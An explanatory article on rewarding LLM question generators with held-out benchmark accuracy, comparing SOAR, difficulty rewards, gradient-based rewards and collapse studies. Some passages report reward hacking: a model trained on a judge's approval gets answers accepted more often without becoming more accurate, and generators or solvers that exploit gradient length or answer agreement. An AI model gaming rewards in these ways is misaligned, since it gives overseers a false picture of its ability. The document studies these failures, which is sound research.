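# Rewarding an LLM question generator with accuracy on a held-out benchmark, and testing whether the gains are real

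## What it means to reward a question generator with benchmark accuracy

A question generator is a language model that writes practice questions for a second language model, the solver. The solver attempts the questions, a training procedure reinforces its correct answers, and the developers check its progress on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Papers also call the generator a proposer, teacher, challenger or questioner, and the solver a student. In many systems, both start as copies of the same model.

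Researchers want question generators because suitable questions are scarce. A solver learns little from questions it always or never answers correctly, and any fixed set becomes too easy as the solver improves. According to *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026), prompting a language model for new questions tends to produce trivial, impossible or ill-posed ones. Researchers therefore train the generator as well, which requires a score for the questions it writes. One such score is the solver's accuracy on a benchmark after it has practised on those questions.

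### The loop and its objective

Suppose a solver answers 20% of the questions on an algebra benchmark correctly. The generator writes 64 algebra questions, each with an answer, and the solver trains on them for a few steps. The solver then answers 23% of the same benchmark questions correctly. The generator's reward for those 64 questions is the difference, three percentage points. A reward of this kind is a held-out reward, and the benchmark questions used to compute it are the reward set.

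Reinforcement learning uses this number to improve the generator, without any explanation of why a set of questions worked. Suppose the generator writes four sets, and four identical copies of the solver practise on one set each. If the copies finish at 23%, 21%, 20% and 18%, the average is 20.5%. The training algorithm then changes the generator's parameters (the numerical weights that determine what text it produces) to make the sets with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to each score's distance from the average. Over many rounds, the generator writes more of whatever preceded high scores. The solver's own practice usually works the same way on a smaller scale. It produces several answers to one question, and the algorithm makes the correct ones more probable.

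In symbols, let $\phi$ stand for the generator's parameters, $\theta$ for the solver's parameters before practice, $X$ for a set of generated questions and $R$ for the reward set. The objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim G_{\phi}}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(\theta'(X),\,R)\big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta'(X)=\mathrm{Train}(\theta,\,X).$$

The objective is to find the generator whose questions, when used to train a solver, give the highest average score on the reward set. The problem has two levels, with the solver's training nested inside the generator's. The inner level trains the solver using $X$, and the outer level adjusts the generator and is the only one that uses $R$. Subtracting the solver's starting score, as in the example, doesn't change which generator is best, because training on every candidate set starts from the same solver.

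The generator doesn't need benchmark questions in its prompt. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system whose generator never has them there and is guided only by the score. But the score takes a lot of compute to obtain. A single score shared by all 64 questions requires a training run and an evaluation, so some methods estimate it from the solver's gradients, the directions in which training would move the solver's parameters.

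Researchers used this objective before applying it to language models. *Learning To Simulate* (Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker, 2018) trained a policy to set the parameters of a traffic simulator, such as the weather and the probability of cars on the road. The policy's reward was the validation accuracy of a vision model trained on the simulated scenes. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of reward to choose distortions, such as rotations and colour changes, for existing training pictures. Its controller sampled about 15,000 combinations of distortions per dataset and scored each by training a small network with it. The search on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took a reported 15,000 GPU hours. The combinations found on ImageNet also reduced errors on other image collections, an early example of testing whether such gains transfer. *Generative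 Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator of synthetic images without trial and error, by differentiating through the learner's whole training run to calculate how each generator parameter affected the learner's final loss. *AutoSimulate* (Behl, Baydin and colleagues, 2020) attributes the heavy computation in trial-and-error systems to treating data generation, training and validation as a single black box, which then needs several compute-heavy evaluations at every step.

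### Rewarding difficulty instead

Most systems that train a question generator with reinforcement learning avoid that expense. They use a difficulty reward, which depends on how often the solver answers the generated question itself correctly, and no benchmark comes into it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the solver answer each new question ten times, treat the most common answer as correct, and compute

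$$r(x)=1-2\,\left|\,\hat p(x)-\tfrac12\,\right|$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The reward peaks at 1 when half the answers agree and falls to 0 when all of them do. (A separate penalty discourages near-duplicate questions.)

Other papers relate the reward to the solve rate differently. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks answers by running code and sets the reward to 1 minus the solve rate, except that a task the solver always or never solves earns nothing. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 to any arithmetic or algebra question on which some, but not all, of the solver's answers agree. Wolf and colleagues count a maths or coding task as useful if the solver succeeds in one, two or three of eight attempts. The table applies each rule to four questions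 with eight attempts each. For the rules that have no independent answer to check against, "correct" means agreement with the most common answer.

| Rule | 2 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 6 of 8 correct | 8 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

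A question that the solver gets right half the time earns the maximum reward under one rule and nothing under another. Each rule is based on a guess about which difficulty teaches the solver the most. Zhao and colleagues define their reward as the model's expected improvement after training on the task, but they calculate it from the solve rate alone, without training the model on the task to see whether it improves. A reward based on held-out accuracy requires that training and measurement.

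The guess can fail because equally difficult questions can differ in training value. A solver might split its answers five to five on three questions: a word problem for which it sometimes sets up the wrong equation, a product of two four-digit numbers in which it sometimes drops a carry, and a question whose wording allows two equally natural readings. Under the formula above, all three earn a reward of 1. Practice on the word problem could well raise the algebra score. Practice on the multiplication will probably do little for it, and practice on the ambiguous question reinforces one arbitrary reading.

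Huang and colleagues note that low agreement often points to an ambiguous or ill-posed question, and they keep only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. Without this filter, the solver's average on general reasoning benchmarks was 26.69 instead of 31.15. But the filter uses the same agreement rate as the reward, so an ambiguous question whose answers split evenly still passes.

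In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take the objection further, writing that the R-Zero score "captures only how confused the solver is". They wanted a solver that uses software tools to inspect images, so they gave the generator a margin reward, equal to the solver's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them. After three rounds with this reward, a 4-billion-parameter solver went from 22.3% to 23.8% on TIR-Bench, a benchmark that requires tool use, while the R-Zero reward left it at 22.1%. On RealWorldQA, which covers everyday scenes, the R-Zero reward did better, with 66.3% against 64.2%. These results modestly support tying the reward to the skill one wants, but the margin reward still doesn't use a benchmark.

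More recent difficulty rewards mostly refine how difficulty is measured. *D²Evo* (2026) aims for a target range of solve rates and starts from real questions of medium difficulty. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for disagreement among several solvers. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question that exactly one of two fixed solvers answers correctly.

Difficulty rewards do produce gains. Huang and colleagues report a rise of 6.49 points in the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Because the system has no reward set, the generator has no benchmark to overfit. However, the reward doesn't measure whether the solver is improving at anything besides the generator's questions. In the same experiments, the average maths score climbed to 49.07 after 45 training steps and fell to 46.52 after 60. Gains can also be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues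 raised a solver's accuracy from 44% to 60% on a set of 100 linear-equation problems, but a comparison run that rewarded output format reached 55.3%, so much of the gain may have little to do with algebra.

### Rewarding a judge's approval

Developers could also use another language model, called a judge model, to grade an answer or a practice question without an answer key. This takes few resources and works where no benchmark exists. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when training optimises the judge's verdict. The experiment trained a model that answers questions and involved no question generator, so its results apply to generators only by analogy.

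In Zhou's set-up, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. An answer key not used in training provided the true accuracy. Over three runs, on all 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to an average of 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The wrong answers had changed, and the judge accepted 91% of them after training, up from 65% before. Judges from other model families also accepted more of them, which rules out a quirk of one judge as the cause.

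A control run supports the causal claim. Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match against the correct answer and kept the algorithm and data the same. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed.

The size of the effect depends on conditions that Zhou chose deliberately. The model had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left room for a large gap between approval and accuracy, since that gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. In a single run with reasoning allowed, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 0.086. Judges can also be made more reliable. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. Still, an uncorrected judge is least reliable when a weak solver faces hard questions, which is also when a developer would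 most want a question generator.

When the reward is accuracy on a held-out set with an answer key, a generator cannot raise it by writing questions that merely look instructive, because the solver has to answer more questions in that set correctly. The increase in correct answers is real, at least on those questions, but it does not by itself show that the solver has become better at algebra.

### Held out from whom?

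In machine learning, held-out data normally play no part in training, so a score on them estimates performance on new questions. The reward set is held out from the solver, which never trains on it. But it is training data for the generator, because every update to the generator's parameters depends on scores from the reward set.

These effects reach the solver through the practice questions. Suppose a third of the reward set consists of word problems about mixing liquids. Practice sets that include mixture problems will tend to receive higher rewards, so the generator will write more of them, and the solver will get extra practice on mixtures without ever training on a benchmark question. Part of its rise from 20% to 23% is then benchmark-specific fitting, meaning a gain that depends on the reward benchmark's items, format, topics or style and disappears elsewhere. The developer cannot tell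 such a gain from a general one using the reward-set score alone, even if the benchmark questions are kept out of the solver's practice.

To separate them, a developer needs four groups of questions. With an algebra benchmark of 1,000 questions, the division might look like this:

- The reward set, 400 questions, supplies the generator's reward and nothing else.
- The selection set, 200 questions, serves for decisions: which checkpoint (saved version of a model) to keep, which settings to use, which batch of generated questions to train on. It never enters the reward.
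- The test set, the remaining 400 questions, comes into use once, after the developer has made every choice.
- The transfer benchmark is a different benchmark, for instance an algebra exam by other authors, that played no part in reward or selection.

A gain that appears on the reward set but not on the test set is specific to the questions in the reward set. If it also appears on the test set but not on the transfer benchmark, it probably comes from something the whole algebra benchmark has in common, such as its topics or answer format. The selection set needs to be separate because choosing a checkpoint is a weak form of training. A developer who keeps the best of fifty checkpoints will tend to keep one that did well partly by chance on the questions used to choose it, so its score on those questions will be too high.

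Papers do not use these names consistently, so a set's name does not reliably indicate its role. In the work of Ruiz and colleagues and of Cubuk and colleagues, the "validation set" supplies the reward. In the work of Such and colleagues, it is the selection set. For their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they computed the generator's signal on 50,000 training images, tuned their settings on 10,000 validation images and reported accuracy on the usual 10,000 test images. Sundaram and colleagues accurately call their reward questions the training set, but they also use it as a selection set, picking the solver that scores best on it.

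## Measuring the reward by training a copy of the solver

The most direct way to compute a held-out reward is to train a copy of the solver on the generated questions, score the copy on the reward set, and then discard it. Sundaram and colleagues built SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL), which works this way. Their paper came out in January 2026 and later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

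Sundaram and colleagues wanted to help a model with problems it cannot yet solve, where it has no correct answers to reinforce. A model that fails a difficult calculus problem can probably still write simple exercises on the chain rule, and practicing on those might help it solve the difficult problem. They tested whether a reward measured on held-out problems could train a generator to write such exercises.

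The generator and the solver both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. To collect hard problems, the researchers had this model attempt each problem in a pool 128 times and kept the ones it never solved. This left 719 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and 1,428 from HARP, a similar collection. The researchers used a random half of each group as the reward set and the other half as the test set.

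### One step of training

A SOAR run lasts up to 200 steps, and each step goes as follows:

1. The generator writes 256 questions, each with an answer, and the program divides them into four sets of 64.
2. The program draws 64 hard problems at random from the reward set.
3. For each set of questions, the program makes four copies of the current solver. Each copy trains on the set for 10 updates, with 8 questions per update.
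4. Every trained copy answers the 64 hard problems, and so does the current solver. A copy's score is its accuracy minus the current solver's accuracy.
5. The average score of the four copies becomes the reward for their set, and all 64 questions in the set receive that same reward.
6. The training algorithm updates the generator, and the program resets the solver by discarding the 16 trained copies.

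The generator is never shown the hard problems. Its prompt, which is the same at every step, contains some sample subjects and an instruction to write a question and an answer in a fixed format. When the researchers put example questions in the prompt in early trials, the generator often copied them.

SOAR also doesn't check whether the generator's answers are correct before training copies of the solver on them. It only checks the format. It rejects an output and samples again if the required tags are missing or a symbolic maths checker can't parse the answer.

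The update in the last step uses an algorithm called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each set's reward with the average reward of the other sets. With $g$ sets and rewards $R_1,\dots,R_g$, the advantage of set $k$ is

$$A_k = R_k-\frac{1}{g-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j .$$

The generator becomes more likely to produce questions in sets with a positive advantage. In the table's invented example, the current solver answers 1 of the 64 hard problems correctly.

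| Set | Correct answers of the four copies | Average | Reward (points) | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2 | +1.56 | +1.56 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.52 |
| C | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1.5 | +0.78 | +0.52 |
| D | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.78 | −1.56 |

RLOO's advantages always sum to zero, so the program can discard badly formatted outputs without biasing the update. Let $\pi_0(z)$ be the probability that the generator produces output $z$, and $\pi_0(S)$ the probability that an output passes the format filter. An accepted output then has probability $\pi_0(z)/\pi_0(S)$, whose logarithm contains the extra term $-\ln \pi_0(S)$. This term is the same for every accepted output, so its gradient cancels when RLOO multiplies the gradient of each log-probability by that output's advantage and adds up the results.

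If the solver went back to its starting point after every step, the generator would only learn to write questions for that one solver. SOAR therefore replaces the current solver when the average reward over the three most recent steps exceeds 0.01. It takes the question set with the highest reward and, of the four copies trained on that set, makes the one with the median score the new solver. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion, and they call the questions in that set promotion questions. Rewards then fall because the new solver starts from a higher score, and the generator has to find questions that help it further. No run had more than four promotions. A generator trained without promotions was less useful.

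### How much information a reward carries

Each copy answers 64 questions, so the smallest possible change in its score is 1.56 percentage points. The promotion threshold of 0.01 is one percentage point, or 0.64 of a question, so it only makes sense as an average over many copies. Three steps include 48 copies, which give 3,072 answers in total. A promotion requires at least 31 more correct answers among those 3,072 than the current solver would have given.

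Chance can move individual scores by more than the threshold. Suppose a copy has a 2% chance of answering each hard problem correctly. It will answer 1.3 of the 64 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the copies' results are independent, the average of four has a standard deviation of 0.56, and the difference between two sets' averages has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so set A's lead of one question over set B in the table above could easily be luck. Averaging all 48 copies would reduce the standard deviation of the average to 0.16, well below the threshold, but the real reduction is smaller because the 16 copies in a step all answer the same 64 problems.

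The design reduces this noise in several ways. Each copy gives its most probable answer instead of a random one, and the promotion rule takes the median copy from the winning set to avoid keeping one that was merely lucky. But the winning set may have been lucky too, since the program picks the best of four. The program also compares the moving average with the threshold at every step, so noise has repeated opportunities to trigger a promotion. In a HARP run that Sundaram and colleagues describe in detail, the reward fluctuated without a trend, then rose steadily from step 18 to step 27 and triggered the first promotion. The second promotion followed another rise between steps 80 and 86.

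A reward for a whole set is also a poor measure of any single question in it. In the example, an excellent question in set D becomes less probable and a useless one in set A becomes more probable. These errors cancel out only over many sets, because helpful kinds of question appear more often in high-scoring sets. A full run of 200 steps trains 3,200 solver copies and produces 800 rewards for 51,200 questions. That may be enough to favour a common type of question, but a rare type will seldom appear often enough for its effect to stand out, however useful it is. Smaller sets would make it easier to credit individual questions, but each set would change the solver less. In the researchers' comparison, sets of 64 questions did slightly better than sets of 32.

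All this training takes a lot of compute. One run used 32 Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues call this the main limitation of the method.

### Results on MATH and HARP

To measure whether the questions were useful, the researchers trained new copies of the original model on generated questions and the hard problems in the reward set, and evaluated these solvers on the test set. Their main measure is pass@32, the share of problems that a solver answers correctly at least once in 32 attempts. Pass@1 is the average share it answers correctly in a single attempt. The table gives means over several training runs, with standard deviations for pass@32. In every row below the third, the solvers were trained on the hard problems plus the named questions.

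| Training data for the solver | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | HARP pass@1 | HARP pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 0.5 | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| Hard problems only, four times the attempts | 1.4 | 12.4 ± 7.4 | – | – |
| 128 questions, difficulty-rewarded generator | 1.0 | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 0.4 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| 128 questions, SOAR generator | 1.6 | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 0.5 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
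| SOAR promotion questions | 1.7 | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 0.7 | 12.3 ± 2.0 |
| 128 real MATH questions | 2.1 | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 0.6 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |
| 128 real HARP questions | 2.4 | 23.0 ± 3.9 | 0.4 | 8.7 ± 1.1 |
| 6,750 real MATH questions | 2.7 | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 1.7 | 16.2 ± 0.4 |

An untrained model solves 7.5% of the problems it had failed 128 times, which can happen by chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts, it has a 68% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 9% chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 new ones. This effect doesn't bias the comparison with direct training on the hard problems, because both sides benefit from it equally.

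Promotion questions raised pass@32 over direct training by 9.3 points on MATH and by a reported 4.2 points on HARP. Of the 360 MATH test problems, the solver got about 68 right at least once in 32 attempts, up from 35. With a single attempt per problem, it still solved only about 6. The promoted solvers, tested without further training, reached 18.1% on MATH and 11.8% on HARP. The gains also partly carried over to OlympiadBench, a third problem set that SOAR did not train on.

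These results come from the test set, so the gains extend beyond the reward problems, but they could still be specific to MATH or HARP as a whole.

The headline numbers also come from the more successful runs. Sundaram and colleagues trained four generators per benchmark, but the figures for promotion questions come from two question sets per benchmark, taken from runs with several promotions, with at least three solvers trained on each set. Sampling 128 new questions from each of the four trained generators is a fairer test of the method because it includes the less successful runs, and it gave gains over direct training of 9.5 points on MATH and 3.0 on HARP.

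To test whether SOAR simply benefits from extra computation, the researchers repeated the direct training on MATH with 128 attempts per problem instead of 32. This gained only 2.8 points, but the result varied so much between runs that the true gain could be considerably larger or close to zero. The larger run also fell short of SOAR's compute budget. Training one solver took about 96 GPU-hours, and four times that is under 400, a fraction of what a SOAR run uses. However, training on the hard problems for longer made test scores worse, so a bigger budget might not have helped.

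**A difficulty reward.** The researchers also trained three generators with the difficulty reward from Absolute Zero in place of the held-out reward. Their average MATH score was five points lower than with SOAR's generators. One of the three produced questions that led to little or no progress, while some of the others worked very well, so the held-out reward's main advantage may be reliability. That conclusion is tentative, since it rests on three generators compared with SOAR's four. The difficulty reward was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers averaged it over each set of 64 questions to keep the two conditions alike, whereas systems such as R-Zero and Absolute Zero score each question separately. The comparison therefore isolates the choice of reward, but it doesn't show that SOAR would beat a difficulty reward used in the normal way. Sundaram and colleagues' ICML abstract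 makes a narrower claim than the earlier version, saying that their reward outperforms "intrinsic learnability rewards" rather than intrinsic rewards in general.

**An untrained generator.** Practising on questions from the original model, which had no generator training, also worked better than direct training on MATH. Some solvers did about as well with these questions as with SOAR's, but the results were more erratic. The researchers conclude that the original model can already write useful questions and that the reward makes it do so more consistently. Whether generator training is worthwhile for a developer depends on SOAR's advantage over the untrained generator, which is smaller than its advantage over direct training.

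On MATH, 128 real questions, written by people, did better than any generated set. On HARP, SOAR's questions matched 128 real MATH questions and beat 128 real HARP questions, but the full set of 6,750 MATH questions did much better. Promotion questions gave about three quarters of the full set's gain on MATH and half of it on HARP. A developer who already has about a hundred suitable real questions should try those first.

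The method is also sensitive to how the generator writes. In a variant where it wrote the question and the answer in separate turns, the rewards soon stopped rising, the generators never got beyond one promotion, and pass@32 on MATH was between 8.0% and 11.4%, about the same as with direct training.

Two choices make the results harder to interpret. The researchers also used the reward set to tune the learning rate, the set size and the promotion threshold, and they tested only one model, which has 3 billion parameters. In the slides *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram says that new results on 8-billion-parameter models follow the same trends, but gives no figures.

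### Useful questions with wrong answers

SOAR's generator often gave wrong answers to its own questions. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, check a sample of 384 promotion questions. It judged that only 32.8% had a fully correct answer, while 64.6% were well posed, meaning complete and solvable.

One example question in Sundaram's slides asks for the area of a one-metre path around a 15-by-8-metre garden, and the generator's answer of 50 is correct. Another asks for the value of $x$ in $x^3-y^3=(2x+3y)y^2$ and gives the answer 3, although the value of $x$ depends on $y$.

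Correctness did not predict usefulness across generators:

| Source of questions | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Difficulty-rewarded generator | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR generator | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| Promotion questions | 64.6% | 32.8% |

The difficulty-rewarded generator had the highest share of correct answers but led to weaker solvers, perhaps because its questions were much less varied. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a solver that is stuck, a question's content and structure matter more than whether its answer is correct.

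Most of the gain might also come from the correct third of the questions, with the rest doing little harm over a few dozen updates. Some could come from learning to format answers, because the solver earns 120 points for matching the generator's answer but also gets 10 or 20 for a wrong answer in the required box. The untrained generator's questions passed the same format filter and helped less, so formatting can't explain the whole gain. Training one solver only on the correct questions and another only on the incorrect ones would separate these explanations better than comparing generators that differ in several ways.

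A held-out reward has no separate term for correctness. A wrong answer lowers the generator's reward only if training the solver copy on it lowers the score on the reward set, and because 64 questions share one reward, a few wrong answers can go undetected. Anyone who wants to reuse the generated questions, for instance as a public dataset, would have to check the answers separately.

### A reimplementation that lost accuracy

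*CompassPlay* (September 2026) proposes a gradient-based reward that takes less compute, and reimplements SOAR for comparison because no public code was available. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, practised on Python tasks. The reward came from about 370 hard problems in the training portion of MATH, each of which the model had failed 32 times. Each step drew 92 of these problems.

In the reimplementation, one SOAR step required 16 solver training runs and 17 evaluations, and 20 steps used 109 GPU-hours. On the same hardware, 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours on average with the gradient-based reward and 71 with a difficulty reward. SOAR therefore used about 11 times as many GPU-hours per step as the gradient-based reward. The 256 questions in a step still received only two to four distinct reward values. When there were just two, the update amounted to dividing the questions into a better and a worse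 group.

The accuracy results were poor. The table shows the average over three coding benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks as training went on.

| GPU-hours used | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 46.63% | 40.54% |
| 20 | 46.78% | 38.36% |
| 40 | 43.94% | 34.42% |
| 60 | 45.75% | 32.40% |
| 109 (end) | 42.15% | 33.16% |

The final scores were 4.5 points below the starting model's in coding and 7.4 points below in mathematics. With a difficulty reward, the same model finished at 57.60% in coding and 47.93% in mathematics.

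This was a single run, and *CompassPlay* lists five deviations from the original recipe:

- The solver copies trained with a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, because the software sampled only one answer per question.
- Each update in the solver's training used only one type of problem.
- The held-out reward replaced the generator's entire reward instead of only the part based on difficulty.
- A promotion changed the model's weights, but the generator received no update on that step.
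- A promotion did not carry over the internal state of the optimizer, the part of the software that applies the updates.

Other differences could matter just as much. The original generator and solver were separate models, while here a single model did both jobs. Updates intended to improve its question writing also changed how it answered benchmark questions, which could by itself have lowered the scores. The practice tasks were Python programs and the reward problems were mathematics, so any benefit had to transfer from programming to mathematics. The run was also very short, stopping at step 20, whereas the first promotion in the HARP run described earlier came only around step 27.

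The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence against SOAR as Sundaram and colleagues designed it, but it does show that the method can fail when transferred to another model and domain with adjustments that seem reasonable. The findings on cost and on the small number of reward values are firmer because they follow from the design. Four sets produce at most four rewards, and training four copies per set requires 16 runs.

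### Does a grounded reward prevent collapse?

When a model practises on its own questions, its accuracy sometimes falls sharply and doesn't recover. Sundaram and colleagues write that "grounded" rewards, those tied to progress on real problems, reliably avoid this instability. Their evidence is that one of three difficulty-rewarded generators failed and none of the four SOAR generators per benchmark did.

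*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the choice of reward cannot prevent collapse unless the system also filters the questions. But the paper uses "grounded" differently, to mean that the reward has access to the correct answer to the generated question, obtained by running a program. It tested no reward based on a benchmark. The generator always received a difficulty reward, and the experiments varied whether the solve rate was calculated using the true answers or the answers the generator claimed.

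The solver had to predict the output of a Python program. It earned a reward for matching the true output or, in the ungrounded version, a reward equal to the share of its 16 answers that agreed with each other. Pu and colleagues used a filter, which they call a gate, to admit a program to the training data only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial programming language whose programs always return a single integer. The untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the artificial-language test.

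| Filter | Solver's reward uses | Generator's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True answers | True answers | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True answers | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed answers | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True answers | True answers | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True answers | Claimed answers | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True answers | 0.002 | 0.38 |
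| Off | Agreement | Claimed answers | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every version learned with the filter on, but every Python version collapsed without it, for one of two reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was correct. A solver rewarded for true answers got programs whose output varied from run to run, for example with the order of items in a set, so the "true" answer meant little. The artificial language rules out such programs, and solvers rewarded for true answers in that language stayed near their starting level even without the filter. The conclusion that no reward is sufficient on its own therefore has an exception in an environment that already prevents ambiguous questions.

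When the solver's reward depended on agreement and the filter was off, the Python system collapsed sooner if the generator's reward used correct answers. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that such a generator writes clean, well-structured programs, which make it easiest for the solver to settle on one answer, right or wrong.

They also let a fraction of the rejected programs through the filter. With 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's agreement and its actual accuracy on the training data grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test barely changed, at 0.668 instead of 0.674. With 40% admitted, test accuracy fell to 0.004. A broader average that included other tasks was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse. The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another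 run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. Accuracy was down to 0.420 at step 450, although admitting 5% from the start had done almost no damage.

SOAR appears to contradict these results, since its solvers improved without a filter for correct or unambiguous questions. One likely reason is that bad questions have little chance to accumulate. In the experiments of Pu and colleagues, admitted programs go into a growing pool, and the same model trains on it for up to 700 steps. In SOAR, copies of the solver are trained briefly and then discarded, and questions have a permanent effect only through a promotion. The promotion rule also acts as a kind of filter, because it accepts a set of questions only after the average score on real problems has risen. SOAR's stability may owe as much to these resets and promotions as to the generator's reward, and the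 published comparisons do not separate the two.

A developer who adopts the reward but lets the solver train continuously on everything the generator writes would lose that protection. Where a program can check the questions, as in coding, it is sensible to add a strict filter, and running each program twice takes far less compute than training 16 copies of a solver.

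## Estimating the reward from gradients

Scoring each of SOAR's 256 questions separately would take at least 256 training runs per step instead of 16, and a single question would rarely change the solver enough for the difference to show up in 64 benchmark answers. Several methods therefore skip the trial training and use the solver's gradients to estimate how a small amount of training on a question would change the solver's loss on the reward set.

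The loss falls as the solver assigns more probability to a correct written solution. It replaces accuracy, which has no useful gradient because a tiny change to the parameters usually leaves every answer unchanged.

### The effect of one small step

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the solver's average loss on the reward set, and $\ell(x;\theta)$ its loss on a generated question $x$ with a correct solution. Their gradients are

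$$g_{\text{ref}}=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta).$$

A gradient has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, so one step of size $\eta$ on question $x$ takes the solver from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\,g(x)$. A Taylor expansion gives the reward-set loss after that step:

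$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta\,g(x))=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g(x),g_{\text{ref}}\rangle+O(\eta^2).$$

When $\eta$ is small, the last term has little effect, and practice on $x$ lowers the reward-set loss by about $\eta\,\langle g(x),g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$. The inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and sums the products. A small step on the question helps on the benchmark if the inner product is positive and hurts if it is negative.

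The reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ determines the direction in the solver's parameter space that most reduces its loss on the reward set. As long as the solver's parameters stay the same, the program can compute $g_{\text{ref}}$ once for the whole batch, then compute only one gradient per question and compare it with $g_{\text{ref}}$.

### Inner product or cosine

Suppose a solver has just two parameters and the reference gradient is $(1,0)$, so at the moment only the first parameter affects the reward-set loss. Practice on question A has the gradient $(3,4)$, and practice on question B has the gradient $(0.9,0.1)$. The cosine divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients:

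$$\cos(g,g_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

| Question | Gradient | Length | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

A scores higher by inner product and B scores higher by cosine. For a very small step, the inner product ranks them correctly. With $\eta=0.01$, A lowers the loss by about 0.03 and B by 0.009. But A moves the second parameter even further than the first, and with a larger step that movement can raise the loss. If the reward-set loss is $\theta_1+2\theta_2^2$ and the solver starts at $(0,0)$, a step of 0.1 on A takes it to $(-0.3,-0.4)$ and raises the loss by 0.02, while the same step on B lowers the loss by 0.09.

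*CompassPlay* uses the cosine for a different reason: the cosine doesn't depend on a gradient's length. A generator rewarded with the inner product can learn to raise its reward by writing questions with longer gradients, even if they point no closer to the reference direction. Long gradients tend to come from answers to which the solver assigns a very low probability, and an answer can be improbable merely because its format is odd.

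However, the cosine no longer estimates the size of the improvement. A question the solver has almost mastered may have a tiny gradient that points in the right direction, and it would still score close to 1. *CompassPlay* limits this problem by also filtering questions by difficulty. It gives the cosine reward only to questions that the solver answers correctly in some, but not all, of eight attempts, and gives the rest a fixed penalty.

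### The reward in a coding system

For its coding experiments, *CompassPlay* uses Absolute Zero's Python tasks and training loop and changes only the generator's reward. The reward set is 32 problems with written solutions from the MATH training set. The generator's prompt never includes these problems, and the solver never practises on them.

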